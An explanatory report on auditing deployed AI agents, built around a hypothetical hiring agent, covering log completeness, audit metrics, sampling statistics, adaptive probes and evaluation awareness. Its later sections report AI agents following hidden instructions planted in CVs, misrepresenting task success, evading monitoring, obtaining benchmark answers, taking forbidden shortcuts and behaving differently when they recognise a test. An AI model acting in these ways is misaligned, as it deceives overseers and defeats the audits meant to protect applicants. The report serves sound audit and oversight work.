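A tamper-evident log can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that checked 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the content. In 74 of those, its software had stopped at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The company could have signed an accurate fingerprint of what it read, but the fingerprint would have covered only the beginning of the page. If the hiring agent's log keeps only the first two pages of each CV, an auditor will never see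 an instruction hidden on the third.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that each important record state whether the recording finished, which set of cases it came from, and what it excludes and why. This helps with known gaps, but to find events that nobody logged, the auditor needs a second record that the agent doesn't write.

*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a system that checks each tool call against the organisation's rules and records the input, the result of every rule, the policy version and a unique identifier. In the setup it studies, a software library around each tool submits calls for checking. If a developer connects a tool without that library, the tool's calls could go unchecked and unrecorded.

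Zhao recommends checking the agent's log against an independent record, and that record against the log. Suppose the mail gateway delivered 27,000 rejections last year, but the agent's log contains only 26,940. Recruiters may have sent the other 60 by hand, or the agent may have sent them without logging them. Until someone finds out which, the auditor can't confirm the employer's claim that a recruiter approved every rejection, even if the 26,940 log entries have no errors. If the agent sent one of the 60, and a complete approval record contains no approval for it, the claim is false.

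The gateway log doesn't show applicants who never received an email, so the auditor should also compare it with the number of applications received and ask what happened to anyone the agent neither rejected nor invited.

### Joining the records of three companies

The employer holds the approvals and the mail gateway's records, the vendor holds the agent's instructions, and the developer holds the model. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, notes that a provider that accesses a model over the internet typically can't see the model supplier's logs. The vendor may therefore know which model it requested but have no record from the developer of which version produced the response.

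The AI Act requires a written agreement between a provider and its suppliers, which covers part of this chain. The agreement must specify the provider's technical access, and since the 2026 amendment the European Commission's *Article 25* has expressly included suppliers of AI models. But the agreement is between the vendor and the developer, and it gives the employer and its auditor no right to see anything.

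Schnurr argues that information should pass along existing contracts, with each company collecting what it needs from its direct suppliers. CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, received support or input for the series from members including Apple and Microsoft, which might prefer this arrangement to answering requests from their customers' customers. It is still the most practical option, because the employer has no contract with the developer and may not know every supplier. However, like the Act's written agreements, it does not work for web services that the agent finds while working.

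The employer's contract with the vendor could require the vendor to:

- record the exact model and instruction versions for every action, and give the employer that record;
- keep old versions of the instructions for 15 months;
- give notice of changes to tools and instructions, as well as to the model;
- preserve its logs when the employer reports a suspected incident, and ask the developer to do the same;
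- let the employer's auditor examine the instructions and settings.

The companies also need a way to match their records. The simplest is a case number that every system copies, so that the auditor can follow application 18442 from the ranking to the delivered email. The agent should also have its own identifier and email account, because the gateway can't distinguish its emails from a recruiter's if they share an account. AAIF proposes shared identity methods and record formats that work across vendors, which would also preserve the evidence if the employer changed supplier. When several agents work together, the Singapore Consensus assigns responsibility for keeping the records coherent to the operator of the software that coordinates them.

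### Confidentiality

A complete log also puts the people in it at risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that such a log may contain personal data and intermediate reasoning, making it a valuable target for attackers. Its suggested remedies include encrypting selected fields, restricting access to stated purposes and limiting how long the organisation keeps the data. The employer could store encrypted CVs separately and put only their fingerprints in the log. The auditor could then check approvals without reading anyone's CV, and request full documents only for its sample. Once the employer deletes a CV, however, nobody can recover it from the fingerprint or reassess that rejection.

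The vendor also has reasons to withhold its instructions. They may be its main trade secret, and an applicant who knew them could write a more effective hidden instruction. A reasonable compromise is secure on-site review, in which the auditor reads the instructions on the vendor's computer, takes notes and leaves without a copy.

The vendor could show the auditor a tidier version of the agent's instructions than the one it uses, so the log should include a fingerprint of the instructions for each decision. The auditor can calculate the fingerprint of the text on the vendor's screen and compare it with the one in the log. A match shows that the agent used those instructions for a particular rejection, and the employer never has to see them.

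For material too sensitive even for this, Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party verify it and report the result, or that the supplier give it to a regulator. The auditor would then have to rely on someone else's conclusion, and should say so in its report.

Regulators can demand more than a private auditor can. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the national authorities that enforce the AI Act can get full access to the documentation and data sets a provider used to develop a high-risk system, when they need it for their work. They can see source code only if it is necessary to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* sets out new powers for the AI Office to inspect premises, order companies to keep data and explain their systems, and appoint outside auditors, for the systems it supervises directly. An audit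 firm hired by the employer has none of these powers, so the employer should secure access in the vendor's contract before buying the agent, when it can still choose another supplier.

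## What an audit should measure

The auditor takes five criteria from the employer's impact assessment and gets access to the records through the employer's contract with the vendor. The auditor still has to turn each criterion into a count that another auditor could repeat. That means deciding what qualifies as a failure, how many chances to fail there were, and which record shows both.

### Six categories to start from

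Rao and colleagues sort the monitoring of deployed AI into six categories, based on 87 papers and three 2025 workshops that included about 200 outside experts. Vadlamani and colleagues use the same categories as types of audit.

| Category | What it covers | A question about the hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Does the agent shortlist suitable applicants? |
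| Operations | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Does every application reach the agent? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Do recruiters catch the agent's mistakes? |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Can text in a CV give the agent orders? |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and internal rules | Did a recruiter approve every rejection? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Do some groups get far fewer interviews? |

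The list is a good check for omissions. Most audit firms would test functionality and security anyway, but they could easily skip human factors. Rao and colleagues found a wider range of unsolved problems in human factors than in any other category, and Vadlamani and colleagues know of no good benchmarks for that category.

The categories cover AI systems in general, and none directly covers whether someone can stop an agent halfway through a task or reverse what it has done. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that keep a memory or act on the outside world. Recoverability means roughly that people can correct mistakes, and governability means roughly that they can stay in control.

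### Eight measures for an agent

Most of the measures below are fractions, so the auditor has to define both parts before testing begins.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Test applications on which the agent's decision matches that of outside recruiters | All test applications | Test runs, and recruiters who do not see the agent's decision |
| Consistency | Test applications that get the same decision in all eight runs | Test applications run eight times | Repeated runs of the same version |
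| Actions outside permission | Tool calls beyond the inventory or the autonomy limit | All tool calls | Action log, checked against the mail gateway and permission records |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | Attacks that fail to change what the agent does | All attacks tried | Test CVs and emails with planted instructions |
| Correct escalation | Cases needing a person that the agent passes to one | All test cases needing a person | Test cases that experts have labelled in advance |
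| Stop and undo | Drills in which the agent stops in time and staff reverse its actions | All drills | Drills on a copy of the system |
| Quality of human review | Planted wrongful rejections that recruiters catch | All planted wrongful rejections | Approval software |
| Harm to affected groups | Interview rate of one group | Interview rate of the comparison group | Application records |

Several of these measures need a second figure. For actions outside permission, the auditor should count attempts and completed actions separately. If the agent tries to send 40 forbidden emails and the mail software blocks them all, no applicant suffers, but the employer learns that its protection depends on one piece of software.

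The auditor should report both the share of cases needing a person that the agent escalated and the share of escalated cases that needed a person. Suppose 20 of 100 test cases need a person. An agent that escalates all 100 catches all 20, but 80 of its escalations waste a recruiter's time, and recruiters who see mostly false alarms will stop reading them carefully. Human review has the same problem, because a recruiter who overturns every rejection also catches every planted error. The auditor can detect this by counting how many sound rejections the recruiters overturn.

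A resistance rate depends on which attacks the auditor chose. Even if an agent resists 98 of 100 attacks, an outsider who discovers one of the other two can put it in a CV for every vacancy. The auditor should therefore describe each successful attack as well as report the rate. They should also submit each CV without its hidden instruction to check whether the instruction changed the result.

To test the stop control, the auditor can start a batch of test applications, give the order to stop, and count the actions that take effect afterwards. If the agent sends one rejection every five seconds and takes two minutes to stop, 24 more people receive an email. Staff can't recall an email the way they can cancel a calendar booking, so the employer might hold approved rejections for an hour before sending them. Deleting a bad note from the agent's memory doesn't correct the rankings that already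 relied on it, so the drill succeeds only if staff can list all of those rankings and run them again.

### Why average success misleads

The hiring agent rejects 27,000 of 30,000 applicants, 810 of them wrongly. If recruiters would have interviewed all of the other 3,000, the agent makes the right decision 97.3% of the time. But it rejects 21% of the 3,810 applicants who deserved an interview. An agent that rejected everybody would be right 87% of the time, because recruiters wouldn't interview most applicants.

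Averages also hide variation between runs. If an agent succeeds with probability 0.95 each time, and the runs are independent, the probability that eight runs all succeed is

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66.

Yao and colleagues introduced this measure, written pass^k for k runs, in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer service requests. A more familiar measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of the k runs succeeds, which for this agent is almost certain. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate eight drafts and keep the one that works, but not a job applicant, who gets one decision.

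The figure of 0.66 is correct only if every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that the agent always succeeds on 95 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other five. Its average is still 95%, but its pass^8 is 0.95. Any value between 0.66 and 0.95 is compatible with the same average, so the auditor can't calculate pass^8 from the average and has to repeat the runs.

These two agents would also harm different people. The erratic agent might reject anyone, and a rejected applicant could do better next time. The consistent agent fails on the same five kinds of application every time, which could include CVs with a career gap. Consistency is therefore not evidence of fairness, and the auditor needs to measure both.

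For the hiring agent, the auditor could submit 200 test applications eight times each and count how many get the same decision every time. The auditor has to restore the agent's memory to the same state before each run, because notes from one run could otherwise influence the next and distort the count.

### Agent reliability in 2026

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed recent evidence in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 26 tasks from τ-bench and 165 from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and working with files. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

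Their score for consistent outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five runs give 0.36, so even a little variation lowers the score sharply.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes it harder for an auditor to compare logs. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to approach a task.

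Most models performed well when tools failed, but many did worse when the instructions were simply reworded. An employer could easily test for this by wording the same job requirements in several ways and comparing the resulting shortlists.

Rabanser and colleagues also asked each agent how confident it was after finishing a task. In recent models, stated confidence came closer to the actual success rate. But on GAIA, the models became no better at giving lower confidence to the answers they got wrong, and some of the newest became worse. This makes it hard to use confidence to decide which answers to escalate. An agent that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a recruiter can't use its confidence to choose which applications to check.

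The study covers only two benchmarks, each with one software setup. It excludes deliberate attacks, so it doesn't estimate how well agents resist hidden instructions. The researchers turned off the models' adjustable randomness where they could, and they acknowledge that this may make agents look more reliable than they would be with the settings that give the best accuracy.

### Comparing outcomes between groups

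Suppose 900 women and 900 men apply to the employer, and 108 women and 162 men get interviews. The interview rates are 12% and 18%, a ratio of about 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb in the US government's 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, a ratio below 0.8, like this one, generally counts as evidence that a selection method has an adverse impact on a group.

Women got interviews at two-thirds of the men's rate, which is a good reason to investigate, but the ratio can't identify the cause. Suppose there were two jobs. One attracted 600 women and 300 men and interviewed 6% of each, which is 36 women and 18 men. The other attracted 300 women and 600 men and interviewed 24% of each, which is 72 women and 144 men. The totals are again 108 and 162, even though the agent interviewed women and men at the same rate within each job. Equal totals can also hide a large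 gap in one job, so the auditor should calculate the ratio for each job as well as overall.

A ratio above 0.8 doesn't show that the agent is fair either. About 130 interviews for women would meet the guideline, 32 fewer than for an equal number of male applicants. The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor compares. The rejection rates are 88% and 82%, and dividing the smaller by the larger gives 0.93, which makes the same data look much less worrying. The employer should therefore name the outcome in its impact assessment, before anyone has seen the results.

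To find out whether the agent causes a difference between groups, the auditor can submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for one detail, such as a two-year career break. Because the agent's decisions vary between runs, some pairs will get different decisions by chance, in both directions. If the CV with the career break loses in 14 of 200 pairs and wins in five, the difference of nine matters more than the 14 losses. Outside recruiters can also read rejected applications from each group and count how many of the applicants they would have interviewed.

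The guideline's legal position in the United States has changed quickly. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the government on the law, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The Justice Department argued that such guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then sent the White House a plan to withdraw its guidelines for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commission approved the withdrawal by 2–1 on 8 December. The government's regulatory agenda had projected that the withdrawal would take effect in January 2027. The EEOC does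 not expect it to change how other agencies use the guidelines, according to the National Law Review.

Employers can still be liable when a neutral-looking method disproportionately harms a protected group, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out. They therefore have good reason to keep calculating the ratio, but they will have to defend 0.8 as their own choice of threshold.

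### Measuring the whole system

Good test results for the underlying model show little about the agent. Rao and colleagues note that companies often embed models in larger systems and workflows, which benchmarks do not currently measure. For example, the hiring agent's model may judge CVs very well, while the software that converts them to text drops the second column of a two-column layout. The model would do well on every test, but it would receive only half the work history of applicants who used that layout.

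The model can also fail a test that the system passes, for example if the model follows a hidden instruction but the mail software blocks the email. An auditor should report both results.

An agent's performance also depends on its setting. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude model ran an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The staff there found it easy to manipulate, which testing among Anthropic's employees had not revealed.

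The auditor should test a copy of the employer's own installation, with the same instructions, tools, permissions and stored notes, connected to a test mailbox. The auditor should examine the whole sequence of actions as well as the final result, because an agent can rank one applicant correctly and still cause harm by reading another's medical email along the way.

### Faults in benchmarks

A vendor may offer benchmark scores as evidence, but some of those scores are poor measurements. Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench contained errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. They found significantly higher accuracy on this corrected set. The agents' confidence also matched their measured accuracy more closely, since a wrong answer key makes an agent that is rightly confident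 appear overconfident.

Other faults are harder to spot. Most benchmarks report a single run in a fixed environment, although the databases and formats an agent works with will change. Some agents can look up the answers online. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge. The judge is often another AI model. Rabanser and colleagues used one for their safety scores and list this as a limitation of their study. Developers can also build a product to do well on a known test, as Vadlamani and colleagues illustrate with Volkswagen's emissions scandal. Some AI models can likewise recognise when someone is testing them.

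The employer's own test set could have a worse fault if its answer key is the recruiters' original decisions. That is the easiest key to use for old applications, but an agent that copied the recruiters' prejudices would get full marks. It is better to have two outside recruiters judge each application without seeing the original decision or each other's. Where they disagree, there may be no right answer, so the auditor should report those applications separately instead of marking the agent wrong. This is slow and fairly expensive, which is one reason Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliable answer keys as a barrier to monitoring.

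### Who sets the pass thresholds

Aviation regulators set numerical safety standards, such as the US target of at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which Rabanser and colleagues cite. Nobody has set comparable numbers for AI agents. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked for agreed baselines and for limits on how far a system may depart from them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act gives providers wide discretion and industry a large role in writing standards, which could weaken the limits on agents. They also argue that the Act's terms for performance (accuracy, consistency and robustness) are poorly suited to agents.

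For now the employer will usually set its own thresholds, and it could choose ones it already meets. A partial safeguard is to derive each threshold from the harm the responsible manager accepted in the impact assessment. The manager accepted about 270 wrongful rejections a year, so recruiters have to catch at least two-thirds of the agent's 810. If the manager had accepted only 135, the lower of the two estimates for recruiters working without the agent, recruiters would have to catch at least five-sixths. The auditor can then check the arithmetic and challenge the figure of 270, which is the manager's judgement about other people's chances of a job.

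Thresholds should also be stricter for agents with more autonomy. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. If recruiters catch two in three of the hiring agent's errors, it can be wrong about 3% of the people it rejects. If it sends rejections without review, it can be wrong about no more than 1% to keep the number of people harmed at 270.

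Once an audit sets a threshold, staff may learn to meet it without improving anything. For instance, recruiters who know how the auditor plants errors could look for signs of a planted CV and approve everything else. The auditor should vary the planted cases in each audit and not reveal which ones they are to the people being tested.

### Payments and spelling errors

A single score can hide the failures that matter most. An invoice agent that fails ten tasks out of 1,000 has a success rate of 99%, whether those failures are misspelled supplier names or unauthorised payments.

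Weighting errors by severity can still hide the difference between frequent minor errors and rare severe ones. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score as 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation times the average severity. A minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent with minor violations in 4% of its tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, and an agent with severe violations in 1% also scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. The researchers publish frequency and severity separately and leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could conceal rare but catastrophic harm.

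An audit can avoid the problem by using different kinds of limit. One confirmed unauthorised payment, or one email that sends applicants' CVs to a stranger, is a failure, however well the agent does elsewhere. Some wrongful rejections and similar mistakes are inevitable, so the audit limits their rate or yearly number. If a figure is ambiguous by itself, such as the ratio of interview rates, crossing the limit means that someone has to investigate.

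### A scorecard for the hiring agent

The first five lines below restate the employer's original audit criteria. Most of the others come from the harm scenarios, safeguards and estimates in the same impact assessment. The assessment didn't cover consistency or escalation, so the employer has to add those two conditions. The thresholds are illustrative, and the reliability of each result depends on the number of tests behind it.

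| Condition in the impact assessment | What the auditor counts | Threshold | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter approves every rejection | Delivered rejections without an earlier approval by a named recruiter | 0 | Single failure |
| Recruiters review rejections properly | Planted wrongful rejections that recruiters catch | At least two in three | Rate |
| | Sound rejections that recruiters overturn | At most one in 20 | Rate |
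| The agent emails only the applicant concerned | Test attacks that send other text or reach another address | 0 | Single failure |
| The memory holds only job-related feedback from recruiters | Sampled notes with anything from applicants' emails | 0 | Single failure |
| Nobody connects a tool before an assessment | Live permissions that differ from the inventory | 0 | Single failure |
| About 270 wrongful rejections a year remain | Estimated wrongful rejections after review, based on outside recruiters' reading | At most 270 a year | Yearly number |
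| A career gap does not lower an applicant's rank | Pairs in which the CV with the gap loses, minus pairs in which it wins | At most 1% of pairs | Rate |
| No group does much worse than another | Ratio of interview rates, overall and for each vacancy | 0.8 | Investigation |
| A named manager can switch the agent off | Actions that take effect more than 60 seconds after the order to stop | 0 | Single failure |
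| Rejected applicants can ask for a review while the vacancy is open | Test requests that a recruiter decides before the vacancy closes | At least 19 in 20 | Rate |
| Added: the same application gets the same decision | Test applications with one decision in all eight runs | At least 95% | Rate |
| Added: emails that mention health go to a recruiter | Test emails about health that the agent passes on | At least 19 in 20 | Rate |

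The scorecard has no total. Some lines catch faults that others miss. For example, the stored note "too long away from the industry" passes the line on memory, but the paired CVs should reveal any effect it has on people with career gaps, provided the auditor tests the agent with its current notes rather than an empty memory.

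## How much test results can show

Several lines of the hiring agent's scorecard allow no failures. An auditor who tests a sample of cases and finds no failures can't conclude that the agent never fails, only that its failure rate is probably below a certain limit. That limit depends on how many cases the auditor tested and how they chose them.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose an agent fails in a share p of all cases, and the result of one case has no bearing on the next. The probability that n cases in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

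(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a test of n cases finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean cases, the limit is 1%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, 300 cases would all be clean less than one time in 20. An agent that handles 30,000 applications a year could still fail on up to 300 of them. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases, which is a full year of applications and 1,000 hours of reading at two minutes each.

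When the auditor does find failures, a larger number replaces the 3, about 4.7 for one failure and 6.3 for two. Suppose again that outside recruiters find six wrongful rejections in a random sample of 600 from the 25,500 applications that the audit firm's AI system didn't flag. The estimate for that group is 255, with a 95% range of roughly 90 to 550, so the auditor can't tell whether the employer met its limit of 270 wrongful rejections a year. With a sample of 600, the recruiters would have had to find no more than two to put the upper limit below 270, even if none of the flagged applications were wrongly rejected.

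The test of the employer's own recruiters has the same problem. They are supposed to catch at least two in three planted errors. If they catch 42 of 60, or 70%, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is about 57% to 81%, so they could still fall below the standard. They would need to catch about 47 before the auditor could be 95% confident that they meet it.

Some lines of the scorecard don't have to be estimated from a sample. If the records are complete, the program that checks approvals can produce a count for the whole year. The auditor should use sampling only for questions that people must judge, such as whether an applicant deserved an interview.

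### When the formula doesn't hold

The formula assumes independent cases, but test cases often resemble each other. The auditor might make 300 test CVs, 30 from each of ten templates. If results within a template have a correlation of 0.2, the 300 CVs carry about as much information as 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) ≈ 44 independent ones. This raises the upper limit from 1% to about 7%.

Repeated prompts inflate the count further. Running each of 200 applications eight times gives 1,600 results, but the repeats add little information about applications the auditor didn't include. For those, the limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures is still 3/200, or 1.5%.

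An ordinary sample may also miss the conditions that cause rare, severe events. If one CV in 5,000 has a hidden instruction, the employer receives about six a year, and a random sample of 300 applications has only a 6% chance of including even one. A sample with no failures would therefore provide almost no evidence about how the agent handles hidden instructions. Attackers also search for weak points instead of choosing inputs at random, so the formula doesn't give an upper limit on how often they succeed.

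The formula also fails if someone can choose which results to report. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing a 100-case test without a failure. A vendor that can run the test five times has a 90% chance of at least one such result. The auditor should set the number of cases in advance and report every run. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of checks. If ten lines of a scorecard each have an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a sound agent will set off at least one in about 40% of audits.

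### Four ways to choose cases

| Design | How the auditor gets the cases | What the results support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of logs | Every logged case has the same chance of selection | A failure rate for the period | Rare situations seldom appear |
| Risk-weighted sampling | Riskier cases have a higher, known chance of selection | A failure rate, plus more detail on risky cases | Less precision about ordinary cases |
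| Simulated cases | The auditor writes them | Behaviour in rare situations with a known right answer | The failure rate reflects the auditor's mix of cases |
| Adversarial testing | The auditor searches for inputs that cause failures | Proof that a particular failure can happen | An unsuccessful search supports no failure rate |

Risk-weighted sampling can measure the error rate in a high-risk group more precisely but make the estimate of total errors less precise. Suppose the agent wrongly rejects 810 of 27,000 people in a year, before recruiters review its decisions. Of these, 324 are among 2,700 applicants with unusual CVs (12%), and 486 are among the other 24,300 (2%). A random sample of 600 would include about 60 unusual CVs, too few to measure their error rate well. If the auditor instead takes 300 from each group, the standard error of the rate for unusual CVs falls from 4.2 to 1.9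 percentage points. But the standard error of the yearly total rises slightly, from about 188 to 203 wrongful rejections, because the sample includes fewer cases from the larger group.

The auditor must also weight the results. The sample of 300 from each group would contain about 42 errors, or 7%. Applying that rate to all 27,000 people would give 1,890 wrongful rejections, more than twice the true number. If the auditor gives some cases no chance of selection, no conclusion about them can be drawn from the sample.

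Logs of real use can reveal failures that nobody would have thought to simulate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. At that rate, a random sample of 150 sessions has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a given kind. Recognising the case is harder, because when an agent overstates its success, the log looks like that of a successful session.

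An auditor with thousands of logs will probably need an automated checker, which can miss failures. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested their checker for cheating against examples that people had identified by hand, and still treated its figures as lower bounds. If a checker catches 80% of real failures and people confirm 40 of its findings, the true number is probably about 50.

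### Adaptive probes

An auditor may have plenty of logs from an old version of an agent but few from the version about to replace it. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) proposes a way to choose a small number of extra trials, called probes, to fill the gaps. The paper calls combinations of situation and action "audit blind spots" if the new agent will often reach them but the logs barely cover them.

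Let d be the share of its time that the new agent would spend on each combination, with later steps counting for less. Let q be the same share in the logs and probes together. Li and colleagues measure the mismatch as

Ψ = Σ d²/q,

summed over all combinations. Ψ equals 1 when the data match the new agent's behaviour exactly. It grows without limit if q approaches zero for something the agent does.

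The choice of probes affects how much they reduce Ψ. Suppose the new agent divides its time equally between two situations, but 99% of the old logs concern the first. Then Ψ = 0.25/0.99 + 0.25/0.01 ≈ 25.3. Adding as many probes of the new agent as there are old logs reduces Ψ to about 1.32 if the probes are split equally between the two situations, but half of them then go to the situation that the logs already cover. If every probe goes to the second situation, Ψ falls to almost exactly 1.

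In each round, the auditor first uses the existing data to estimate how the environment responds to each action and where the new agent would spend its time. A program then finds the set of probes that reduces Ψ the most, considering only sequences that could occur, since a car can't be in a lane without first driving there. The auditor runs those probes and adds the results to the data. After the last round, the auditor weights each recorded result by d/q to estimate the new agent's average performance.

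Li and colleagues tested the method on a small grid puzzle, a simulated moon landing and a driving simulator with real traffic logs. The table compares the estimates' error with and without probes. The units differ between rows.

| Experiment | Logged runs | Probes | Error from logs alone | Error when probes run the new agent | Error with adaptive probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzle (mean squared error) | 100 | 5 | 8.81 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
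| Moon landing (mean squared error) | 1,000 | 50 | 120.7 | 74.9 | 28.1 |
| Driving (root mean squared error × 100) | 1,000 | 50 | 3.82 | 2.34 | 1.13 |

In the grid puzzle, five adaptive probes cut the mean squared error about a hundredfold. Adding 400 logged runs without any probes reduced it only from 8.81 to 5.67, because the old agent kept avoiding the same places. Running the new agent directly took between 10 and 20 trials to match the five adaptive probes. The probes' advantage shrank with larger test budgets, and in one driving test, with 500 logged runs and 100 probes, running the new agent gave the smaller error. The improved moon landing estimate was still typically off by about 5 points on a true score of about 14.

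The method's assumptions make it hard to apply to an office agent. The auditor must know how likely the agent is to take each action in each situation, and what happens next must depend only on the current situation and action. The method then estimates how the environment responds, whereas an auditor of the hiring agent can already predict how a mail server will respond and wants to find out how the agent will judge a CV. None of the experiments involved an agent built on a language model. The method estimates average performance, and Li and colleagues leave the worst outcomes to future work.

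Looking for blind spots is still useful without the mathematics. If the employer is about to recruit nurses for the first time, last year's logs contain no applications from nurses, however large the logs are. The auditor should spend most of the test budget on applications from nurses.

### Auditing as constraint monitoring

A yearly sample gives only one estimate. Vadlamani and colleagues propose continuous auditing, in which someone intervenes when the estimated risk of violating a constraint, such as a limit on unfair decisions, passes an agreed threshold. An audit would then succeed if the developers used its results to produce an update that kept the risk under control.

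For the hiring agent, the constraint could be that no more than 1% of delivered rejections are wrongful, and outside recruiters could read 100 random rejections a month. If they found no wrongful rejections in three months, the upper limit on the wrongful rate would be 1%, provided the agent hadn't changed. But an auditor who tests each month's results separately at the 5% level has up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Vadlamani and colleagues point to statistical methods for sequential decisions, some of which remain valid however often the auditor checks the results.

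Statistics can't determine what the constraint should be, however. Vadlamani and colleagues acknowledge that safety is much less precisely defined than fairness, and that many researchers assume "we know unsafe behavior when we see it". Correct answers may also arrive late or never. For example, nobody will observe how a rejected applicant would have performed in the job. The fairness method that Vadlamani and colleagues use as an example requires the audit data to be exchangeable with earlier data, meaning that the order of the cases makes no statistical difference. That condition can fail if an agent's behaviour drifts.

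People add more uncertainty, because the effect of an agent's faults can depend on how carefully recruiters review its decisions. Vadlamani and colleagues suggest measuring the risk from people and AI together. The employer's limit of 270 already does this, since it applies to the wrongful rejections that remain after recruiters' review. Their position paper doesn't test the approach on an agent.

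### Agents that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it doesn't, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of its behaviour in tests.

Some models can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of nine leading models scored 0.83 on it overall and 0.95 on agents' tasks. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real case, so guessing would give 0.5. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a case in which a model worked out which benchmark it was taking and obtained the answers.

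*EvalDetectBench* separates the ability to detect a test from the tendency to act on that knowledge. That tendency matters more to an auditor, and the evidence about it is mixed. Anthropic's investigators examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its safety audit and concluded that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), who quotes these figures in the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

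Another forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), reports a small experiment on that question. In a task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single task.

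A larger comparison found the opposite effect. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests with the same models in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed the results a lot, and telling it an incorrect objective moved them in the opposite direction.

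These findings may conflict less than they seem to. The line in peralice's experiment also revealed part of the benchmark's objective, which was to measure behaviour. An agent's guess about what the auditor wants may therefore matter more than whether it knows it is being tested. For the hiring agent, a batch of CVs that differ only in a career break makes the auditor's purpose fairly obvious. Mixing the pairs with ordinary applications, and submitting the two CVs of each pair days apart, would hide it better.

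### Written reasoning as evidence

An auditor who reads what an agent writes while it works may still miss that the agent is aware of being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats written statements of this awareness as only a lower bound, because a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with publicly available weights and found that their internal representations of being tested differed from what they wrote.

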